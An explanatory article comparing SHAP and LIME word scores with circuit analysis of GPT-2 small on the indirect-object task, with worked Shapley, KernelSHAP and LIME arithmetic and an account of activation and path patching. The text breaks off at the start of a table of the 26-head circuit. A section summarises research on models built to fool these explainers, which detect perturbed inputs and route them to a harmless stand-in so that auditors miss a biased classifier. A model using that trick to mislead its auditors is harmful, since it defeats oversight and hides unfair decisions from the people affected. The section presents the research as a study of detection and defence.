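# Comparing circuit explanations of language models with SHAP and LIME

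## Two ways to explain one prediction of a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and gives every possible next word a probability. Developers build one by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its probabilities fit a large body of text. Nobody writes down the rules the finished model uses to produce an output, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Their field is called interpretability or explainability.

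SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Each gives every word of the input a score for its influence on the output. Circuit analysis identifies the parts inside the model, and the connections between them, that produce the output. The two approaches can therefore give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and it is hard to say which is more accurate without first settling what each one claims.

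### A sentence with two names

Most readers would continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (the person who receives the drink), so researchers call the task of finding her name indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this task to study the inner workings of GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by present standards. They chose the task because a simple rule solves it: give the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They generated prompts like this one from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

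Measuring how firmly the model settles on "Mary" takes one more idea. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. It then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and since both probabilities share the same divisor, it has a simple meaning:

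logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln( p(Mary) / p(John) )

A logit difference of zero means the two names are equally probable, and a positive value favours "Mary". Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%, presumably because the sentence can also continue with words like "the" or "his". The logit difference excludes those other continuations and compares only the two names.

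Other papers report lower accuracy for GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts it at 79.7%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) denies that the model solves the task at all, reporting that the correct name was the model's top choice 13% of the time and beat the subject's name 57% of the time. The 13% is a stricter count because the name has to beat the whole vocabulary. The 57% looks like the same measure as Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, so different prompts are a likelier cause of that gap than different scoring. Anyone who borrows the task should check how the model does on their own prompts before explaining why it succeeds.

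### What the model does with the prompt

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of that position's residual stream, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream itself does no computing, and each output stays in it for later parts to use unless one of them cancels it.

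Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both add to the stream. For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from and what information it takes can be studied separately. An MLP layer works only on the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes these layers as doing much of the more abstract processing. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

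The model predicts the next token by converting the stream at the last position into logits. In the IOI prompt, the last token is "to", and the stream there initially holds only that word and its place in the sentence. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any information about Mary and John must arrive through them. It therefore makes sense to look inside the model for the heads responsible.

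Because the final stream is the sum of the starting value and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, a researcher can remove or replace one term and measure the change in the logit difference. Each output also stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote, and connections can run between layers that are far apart.

### Two answers to "why Mary?"

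SHAP and LIME explain a prediction by giving each word of the prompt a score. They compute the scores by deleting or replacing words in many combinations and recording how the output changes. If the output measured is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", a positive score means the word pushed the model towards "Mary", and a negative score means it pushed the model towards "John".

Some of what a good list should contain follows from the task. The word "Mary" should score high. The second "John" should too, although John is the wrong answer, because this second mention is the best evidence for "Mary". If it were replaced with "Peter", the sentence would no longer give any reason to choose Mary over John, since Peter could have handed the drink to either.

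The circuit explanation describes a process. According to Wang and colleagues, some heads at the second "John" detect that this name has appeared before. Other heads, at the final "to", receive that signal and use it to make a last group of heads attend less to John. That last group copies the remaining name to the output.

The scores show which parts of the input the output depended on, while the circuit describes the steps the model took from input to output. Wang and colleagues found that the steering signal has two parts, which amount to "avoid the name John" and "avoid the position where the first John stood", and that the position matters more. A high score for the second "John" is consistent with either part or any mixture of them. Likewise, a list of heads doesn't by itself show how much the word "store" contributed.

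Which explanation is more useful depends on who will use it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods, lists developers who want to debug a model, researchers who want to improve it, practitioners who have to check it against regulations, and end users who want to know whether they can rely on it. End users can read a sentence with some words highlighted, but a graph of attention heads would mean little to most of them. Word scores also require less access to the model. A customer of a commercial service can compute them from inputs and outputs alone if the service returns probabilities, while finding a circuit requires the model's internals.

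A developer may want to predict where the model will fail, which word scores for existing prompts don't readily show. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model works by detecting repetition, repeating Mary's name as well should confuse it, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

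### Accurate and convincing are different things

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. In the paper's example, a judge receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

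Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have one of these qualities without the other. A copy of all the numbers in the model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader could understand it. If someone instead asked people which words they would rely on themselves and presented the answers as the model's reasons, readers would find the explanation entirely plausible, even though it would not be based on the model at all.

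It is particularly easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one on the IOI task, because everyone already knows how they would solve it. Highlights on "Mary" and the second "John" look right, and so does a circuit that finds the repeated name and copies the other, but this isn't evidence that either explanation is faithful. If a method gave its highest score to "store", that would look wrong, but the model might really depend on "store", or the method might be in error. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

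For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out measuring how well users perform with an explanation. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better because highlighted content words signal a correct answer, even though every highlight would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a test shouldn't depend on the correct answer to the task, so explanations have to cover the prompts on which GPT-2 small prefers "John" as well as they cover the others.

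They don't expect any method to pass such tests everywhere. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a single input. On that view, it is reasonable to ask whether circuits are more faithful than SHAP for GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, but too broad to ask whether they are more faithful in general.

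The definition still leaves unclear what counts as a "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg report that some tests rest on the assumption that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample, since many programs return the same sorted list by entirely different methods. The disagreement matters for SHAP and LIME because scores computed only from inputs and outputs cannot distinguish two such models. This is not a defect if the assumption is correct. However, Lyu and colleagues' position seems better, and it implies that the scores can be faithful about what the output depends on without showing how the model produced it.

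### One prompt or many

SHAP and LIME explain one input at a time, so their scores for the Mary prompt apply only to that prompt. Lyu and colleagues call such explanations local, and those that cover the model's behaviour over a range of inputs global. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes LIME and two adaptations of SHAP as local, and ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, as global. The IOI circuit also fits the global category. Wang and colleagues judged it by its average logit difference over many prompts, and a circuit can do well on average but miss something about a particular prompt. SHAP scores for one sentence and the published circuit therefore explain different things.

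How much this matters depends on how much a model's workings vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, on six tasks including IOI, in five models of two to four billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the top-scoring 10% of the model's heads and MLPs. They then built a circuit for each task from the components that appeared in at least half of its examples. With EAP-IG, a fast method for scoring a model's connections and components, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single example's circuit, which suggests that the model uses mostly the same components across prompts. But when they required a component to appear in every example, average coverage fell to 38.5%, and when they used single neurons inside the MLPs in place of whole components, the median at the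 original threshold was 3.9%. Removing a different task's circuit also hurt accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points, so the 88.6% figure may be high because many of the recurring components are ones that the model needs for nearly everything.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced one circuit in GPT-2 small for each IOI prompt that the model got right. The circuits fell cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. In the running example, Mary comes first. If the names are swapped so that the prompt begins "When John and Mary", the model still answers "Mary" but uses a circuit from the other group. One of the heads that copy the name to the output appears in both groups but receives different signals in each. When the recipient comes second,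 earlier heads mark her name as the second item of a pair, whereas when she comes first, the model uses more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions of the signals come from another language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the template instead.

The same heads can recur across prompts while carrying different information, and a circuit that only lists heads would not show the difference. A fair comparison could put SHAP or LIME scores for a single prompt next to a circuit for that prompt, the kind of circuit Franco and colleagues use. Alternatively, it could average the word scores over many prompts. The IOI templates make this possible because every prompt contains a recipient, a first mention of the subject and a second mention of the subject, so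 one can average the scores for each role. Averaging would make little sense for ordinary text, because the words of one sentence don't correspond to the words of another.

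## How SHAP and LIME score the words of a prompt

SHAP and LIME both run the model on partly deleted copies of a prompt, and they differ mainly in how they turn the outputs into scores for the prompt's words. This section explains SHAP first because its arithmetic is easier to state exactly, although LIME is older.

### Dividing the output among the words

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In game theory, the members are called players, and every subset of players has a payoff. In SHAP, the players are the words of the prompt, and a subset's payoff is the model's output when only those words are present.

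A word may contribute a lot alongside some words and nothing alongside others. Shapley's solution is to add the players (here, the words) one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the payoff changes when each one joins.

In this example with invented values, the players are three words of the IOI prompt: the first "Mary" (A), the first "John" (B) and the second "John" (C). The rest of the sentence stays in place. The payoff is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so positive numbers favour "Mary".

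| Words present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

If the words join in the order A, B, C, then A raises the logit difference from 0 to 1, B lowers it to 0, and C raises it to 3, so their contributions are 1, −1 and 3. In the order B, C, A, they are −1 for B, 0 for C and 4 for A. The averages over all six orders are 13/6 (about 2.17) for A, 1/6 (0.17) for B and 4/6 (0.67) for C. The second "John" (C) gets a positive score because it adds 3 when both first mentions are already present, even though it favours "John" when it is the only one of the three present.

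Going through the orders one by one soon becomes hopeless. The full IOI prompt has 13 words, which can join in more than six billion orders. But a word's contribution depends only on which words came before it, whatever their order, so we can group the orders by subset. For a prompt of M words, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v is the payoff. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the words of S come before i. With three words, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other words, and 1/6 when it contains just one. For A this gives 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 4, which is again 2.17. The 13-word prompt has 8,192 subsets, which is manageable, but every extra word doubles the number.

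Why this average and not some other? Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of a baseline plus one score for each feature present, and they ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the scores add up to the model's output for the full input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the scores add up to 3.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
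- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

They use a 1985 result by Young to prove that only the Shapley values have all three. Game theorists often state the conditions a little differently. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) list efficiency (the scores add up to the total), symmetry (players that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores) and the null player condition (a player that never changes the payoff gets zero).

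The proof doesn't specify what the model should receive in place of a missing word. A different removal rule produces a different game, whose Shapley values have the same three properties. Lundberg and Lee define the payoff as the model's expected output given the words that are present, averaged over what the missing words might have been. This is difficult to compute, so they suggest shortcuts, such as assuming that the missing features are independent of the others. That is a poor assumption for a sentence, where words like "gave a" make some next words much more likely than others.

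### The same values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee also found that a regression can produce the Shapley values, and they call this version KernelSHAP. Each copy of the prompt becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every word present. KernelSHAP then fits a linear model that predicts the payoff from the row, and its coefficients are the scores. The fit minimises the squared errors after multiplying each by a weight that depends on how many words the copy keeps:

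weight(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The formula divides by zero for the empty prompt and the full prompt, so their weights are infinite and the linear model has to match both payoffs exactly, which gives the method its local accuracy.

We can solve the three-word example by hand. The six copies with one or two words all have weight 1/3, so they count equally. The intercept must be 0 and the scores must add up to 3. We write a for A's score. The copy with only A has a payoff of 1, so its error is a − 1. For the copy with B and C, the linear model predicts 3 − a and the payoff is −1, so the error is 4 − a. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest at a = 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. The same reasoning puts B at 0.5, halfway between −1 and 2, and C at 1, halfway between −1 and 3. These scores add up to 4 instead of 3, and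 subtracting a third from each corrects the total with the smallest increase in squared error. The scores are then 2.17 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.67 for C, which are the Shapley values.

For the general proof, which is longer, *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) points out that the Shapley formula and the regression solution are both linear in the payoffs. It is therefore enough to check that they agree for games in which one subset has a payoff of 1 and all the others have 0.

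On longer prompts the weights are very uneven. With 13 words, a copy that keeps only one word, or all but one, has about 460 times the weight of a copy that keeps six or seven. Copies of middling size still matter as a group because there are far more of them. When there are too many copies to run, KernelSHAP runs only a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee report that estimating all the scores together this way takes fewer runs of the model than estimating them separately, for similar accuracy.

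If we drop the two exact conditions and give all eight copies equal weight, the best linear fit has scores of 2, 0 and 0.5, with an intercept of −1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that an unweighted fit always produces the Banzhaf values, another quantity from game theory. A player's Banzhaf value is the average of its contributions to every subset of the other players, weighted equally. A's score of 2, for example, is the average of 1, 1, 2 and 4. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits the result to Hammer and Holzman.

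Both sets of scores are correct by their own criteria. The unweighted fit has the smallest total squared error over all eight copies, but it predicts a logit difference of 1.5 for the full prompt, where the payoff is 3. The Shapley values match the full prompt's payoff exactly and fit the partial copies less well. Someone who wants to explain the model's answer to this prompt will probably prefer the Shapley values, since the unweighted fit leaves half of the logit difference unexplained.

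### LIME for text

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A local explanation only has to approximate a model's behavior for small changes to a single text. A linear model may do this well even when the original model is too complicated to describe simply as a whole.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives an example of how the method can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of the test posts. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned from the message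 headers, and its accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the default software does with a text:

1. It lists the distinct words and counts them. Call the number d.
2. For each copy, it picks a random number of words to delete, from 1 to d, and then picks that many words at random. If a word occurs more than once, all its occurrences go.
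3. It runs the model on every copy, 5,000 of them by default, and records the output, usually the probability of one class.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original text.
5. It fits a linear model to the outputs, with the presence or absence of each word as the inputs, and returns the coefficients as scores.

The last step fits the linear model by ridge regression, which slightly penalises large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau show that with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the penalty hardly matters. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words get a score. They select the most useful words with Lasso, a method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the linear model to those words alone.

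Step 2 causes problems for the IOI prompt. By default, the software deletes both occurrences of "John" together and gives them a single score, even though they play different roles in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. "To" also occurs twice, and deleting it removes the last word of the prompt, so the model has to continue from "drink", where a name isn't a natural next word. LIME users should therefore make each occurrence a separate feature and keep the final "to" in place for this task.

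The closeness weight depends only on the number of deleted words, s:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls and is 0.25 by default. For a text of three words, the original has a weight of 1, a copy with one word deleted has 0.76, a copy with two deleted has 0.24, and the empty copy has 0.0003. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetrical, so nearly empty copies count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty copies almost no weight.

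In the invented example, LIME's weights change the scores a lot. A fit that uses each of the eight copies once, with these weights, gives scores of 2.87, 0.87 and 1.63. Real LIME samples its copies at random, so it wouldn't return exactly these numbers. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the drop from deleting one word at a time from the full prompt.

| Method | A, first "Mary" | B, first "John" | C, second "John" | Sum |
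|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear fit with LIME's closeness weights | 2.87 | 0.87 | 1.63 | 5.37 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

LIME's weights move the scores towards the last row, and a smaller bandwidth would move them further. This is because the logit difference falls steeply when any one word is missing, and LIME's fit gives most weight to prompts close to the full one. The scores no longer add up to 3, which LIME doesn't require. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement and that its scores therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

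Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. When they explained a prediction with different bandwidths, the word "came" scored negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Their other results are more favourable to LIME. If a model's output depends only on whether certain words are present, LIME gives those words large scores and the rest scores near zero. If a model is linear, each word's score is roughly proportional to its coefficient in the model times a measure of how frequent the word is in the text and how rare it is elsewhere.

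These proofs don't cover GPT-2 small, because they apply to models that read a text as an unordered collection of words. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is far from linear even near the input, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. In the invented example, the unweighted fit accounts for about 63% of the variation in the eight payoffs. The rest comes from words acting together. For example, C raises the logit difference by 3 if A and B are both present, but not at all if only one of them is.

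### Choices that change the scores

Two people can run SHAP on the same model and prompt and get different scores without either making a mistake. *Explaining by Removing* describes such methods by how they remove features, which output they examine and how they summarise the results. For language models, the choice of features and the number of samples also affect the scores.

The features can be words, tokens or longer phrases. "Mary" is a single token for GPT-2, but a rare name may be split into several, and deleting one of them leaves a fragment that isn't a name. Combining features can also change their total score. In the invented example, the two occurrences of "John" have a Shapley value of 0.5 if they are treated as one player. As separate players, they have values of 0.17 and 0.67, which add up to 0.83. Adding up a word's token scores can therefore give a different result from scoring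 the word directly.

The removal rule probably matters most. For older classifiers that only counted words, removing a word meant setting its count to zero. Deleting a word from a GPT-2 prompt shifts every later word one position earlier, and the IOI circuit relies partly on position to avoid the wrong name. Replacing the word keeps the others in place, but the replacement has its own meaning. If "Peter" replaces the second "John", the score compares John giving the drink with Peter giving it. Deleting that "John" instead would compare the sentence with an ungrammatical one. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a second language model fill the gaps, so that every copy is a fluent sentence. The removal rule also affects tests of whether the scores are faithful, and tests of circuits have the same problem.

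The choice of output can reverse the sign of a word's score. Suppose we convert the logit differences of the invented example into the probability of "Mary" when only the two names are possible. The payoff is then 0.5 with none of the three words and 0.95 with all of them, and the Shapley values become 0.42 for A, −0.04 for B and 0.07 for C. The first "John" (B) counted slightly in favour of "Mary" before and now counts slightly against it, although the model's behaviour is the same. A probability can't rise much once it is near 1, so the conversion shrinks the large increases from adding B or C last more than it shrinks the other changes. LIME's default output is a probability, while research on circuits mostly uses logit differences, so a comparison should use the same output for both.

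SHAP and LIME explain a single number, so an answer of several tokens has to be reduced to one. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Adding their logarithms gives one number to explain. However, long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, which makes it hard to compare a right and a wrong answer of different lengths. Scoring only the first token avoids this problem, but it ignores the rest of the answer and can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

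Sampling adds some noise to the scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores converge as the number of copies grows, but the number needed to guarantee this is impractically large, since it includes a factor of about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. In their experiments, 5,000 copies were enough for the scores to match the theory closely on reviews of about 30 distinct words. According to *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), one group found that small changes of wording could also alter LIME's explanations, but later work argued that the design of that experiment may have made LIME look less stable than it is. Running the method several times on an unchanged prompt shows how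 much of the variation comes from sampling.

### Versions for language models

SHAP and LIME require a single number as output, but people mostly use language models to write longer responses. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts SHAP to whole responses. It removes tokens from the prompt, joins the rest and runs the model on the shortened prompt. The number it explains is the similarity between this response and the response to the full prompt, based on the words they share, with rare words counting more than common ones. This measure can miss important differences in meaning, since "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share nearly all their words.

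TokenSHAP's formula also differs from Shapley's. For each token, it takes the average payoff of the sampled copies that contain the token and subtracts the average payoff of those that don't. Applied to all eight copies in the invented example, the formula would give 2, 0 and 0.5 before rescaling, which are again the Banzhaf values. The smallest sample the method allows contains only the copies that lack exactly one token. The scores are then 1.5, −1.5 and 0, so the first "John" appears to push strongly towards "John". These scores still rank the three words correctly, but their signs and sizes can't usefully be read as Shapley values.

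Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts, which they assumed should get low scores. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. When they asked a language model to judge the words' importance instead, the gap was 0.019. Random scores produced a gap of 0.017, though they should produce none, so all three figures must be fairly noisy. They also acknowledge that the method's scores vary between runs and that adding up separate contributions may misrepresent tokens that interact.

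Naudot and colleagues describe a problem with Shapley values when a model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. The values add up to the right total because each intermediate subset appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. They don't cancel if the model runs twice on the same subset and responds differently. Storing the first response for each subset and reusing it makes the scores add up again, but Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is. The problem doesn't arise in the IOI task if the payoff is the logit difference, which the model computes without any random choice.

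They also compare variants that need less computation. One deletes a single feature at a time. Its scores can sum to a total far from that of the Shapley values, as the 9 in the last row of the table above shows. Another computes Shapley values within a small window that slides along the prompt, keeping the text outside it unchanged. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini on lists of four to ten symptoms, they measured how closely each variant matched the standard calculation. The version with stored responses matched most consistently, a window of three features came second, and single deletion fluctuated. They used only one model and describe the experiment as an illustration of their theory.

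*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids evaluating an exponential number of subsets. It scores the tokens of a context by their contributions to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a token from the most similar stored examples. For a classifier this simple, adding one example to a subset changes the payoff by 1, −1 or 0, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of tokens. However, the Shapley values are computed for the classifier, so they explain the language model only as far as the classifier behaves like it.

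### Why these two became the usual baselines

SHAP and LIME are natural baselines, or familiar methods to compare a new one against, because they work with any model that returns a usable number. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, call such methods more versatile than those designed for one type of model, because they don't require access to the model's internals. Both have free software, which Ribeiro and colleagues published with the LIME paper and Lundberg and Lee with the SHAP paper. SHAP's scores also provably satisfy a set of stated properties. Their wide use is another reason to choose SHAP and LIME. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, lists them among the main tools for explaining a prediction after the fact, and a reader who knows only two methods of feature attribution will probably know these.

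None of these reasons has much to do with accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni caution that explanations added after training may not reflect how the model actually reached its output, and *LLMs for Explainable AI* makes a similar point about internal workings. Shapley's conditions guarantee that a payoff is divided consistently, but they do not guarantee that the payoffs were the right thing to measure.

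There is some evidence that other methods do better. *LIME-LLM* reports that its new version of LIME improves on standard LIME by 34% to 135% in ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which random scores get about 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. If those are relative gains, standard LIME must have scored below 0.43 on at least one task, which is worse than chance. The new version also frequently beat integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along a path from a neutral input to the real one. These results come from the method's developers, so they warrant some caution.

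Anyone who can extract a circuit has access to the model's internals, so they could also use integrated gradients or another method that relies on this access. A circuit could beat SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, and still do worse than a different way of scoring words.

### Models built to fool them

The copies with missing words don't look like ordinary inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that wants to use a racist classifier but has to let a regulator examine it with these tools. The company uses the racist classifier for real people and adds a detector that sends altered inputs to a harmless second classifier. Since SHAP and LIME compute their scores mainly from altered inputs, they describe the harmless classifier.

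Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets: the criminal records of 6,172 defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data), crime statistics for 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German credit applications. Their biased classifiers used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. When the harmless classifier relied on one irrelevant feature, LIME ranked that feature first for all the test cases in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. The attack was less effective against SHAP, moving race or gender out of first place for 84% of the COMPAS cases, 100% of the communities and 85% of the credit applications. With two irrelevant features, the rates for the first two datasets fell to 67% and 71%. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one accounts for the output.

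The disguised model still had to make the biased decisions on real people. The versions built to fool LIME always did, but those built to fool SHAP agreed with the original biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset, because the detector sometimes mistook a real person for an altered input. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes the agreement as nearly perfect, which fits the LIME results but not the SHAP results.

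The attack depends on detecting the altered inputs, so an obvious defence is to make them harder to recognise. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) takes this approach. Its title refers to the Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* considers outside auditors, who usually can't inspect a model's internals and so can't switch to a method that needs them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the attack on the COMPAS data.

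Slack and colleagues didn't test text, but a detector could presumably spot altered text easily, since a sentence with half its words missing is hard to mistake for a normal one. A language model that wasn't designed to fool LIME or SHAP may still have a milder version of this problem. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary writing, so its output for "When and went the, John a to" may reveal little about how it handles the full sentence. KernelSHAP gives the most heavily damaged copies as much weight as the nearly intact ones, so it is more vulnerable to this problem than LIME, even though it was harder to fool deliberately.

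## How a circuit is found inside a model

SHAP and LIME score words by changing the prompt and running the model again. Researchers find circuits in a similar way, but they change what one part of the model passes on to the others and measure how much the logit difference changes.

### The model as a graph

To search a model systematically, researchers represent it as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. All components share the residual stream, so each one connects to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. The number is so high because each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Queries and keys together determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them.

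A circuit is a subset of these connections that leads from the input to the logits. Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, researchers can change a single term, such as what a head in layer 7 contributes to a head in layer 9, without changing the others.

### Activation patching

The usual way to change a term is activation patching, which takes the new value from a second prompt. For the IOI task, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The model then finds "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three runs. The logit differences here are invented:

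1. The clean run uses the original prompt and stores the output of every component. The logit difference is 3.5.
2. The corrupt run does the same with the Sally prompt. The logit difference is 0.
3. The patched run uses the original prompt again, but one head's output comes from the corrupt run. Everything after that head runs as usual. If the logit difference is now 2.5, the head's effect is 1.

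Patching also works in the other direction, by running the Sally prompt and restoring one head's output from the clean run. The two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads could supply the name "Mary" without the other. Corrupting one of them would hardly change the output, but restoring one might bring back the right answer.

The result also depends on the second prompt. A head that only detects that "Mary" is a name produces the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect, even if the model's answer depends on it. SHAP has the same problem when "Peter" replaces "John", because both are names.

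Wang and colleagues used a second set of prompts, each with three unrelated names. To remove a head altogether, they replaced its output with its average over those prompts, taken separately for each template. The average preserves the fact that the head outputs a name, but not which name. They had also tried setting outputs to zero, which gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output.

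Ordinary patching doesn't show how a head affects the answer. A head in layer 2 might influence the logits directly or only through a head in layer 9. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. To measure a head's direct effect, for example, they changed its output only along routes to the logits that pass through no other head.

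### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero), raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called these three heads name movers. On average, the name movers gave the recipient's name an attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

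Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8. These heads work at the final "to" and attend mostly to the second "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The four heads pass on the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so they must get this information from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced it to heads at the second "John". Patching in those heads' outputs from sentences that changed the position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the four later heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared.

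The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Position where it works | What it does |
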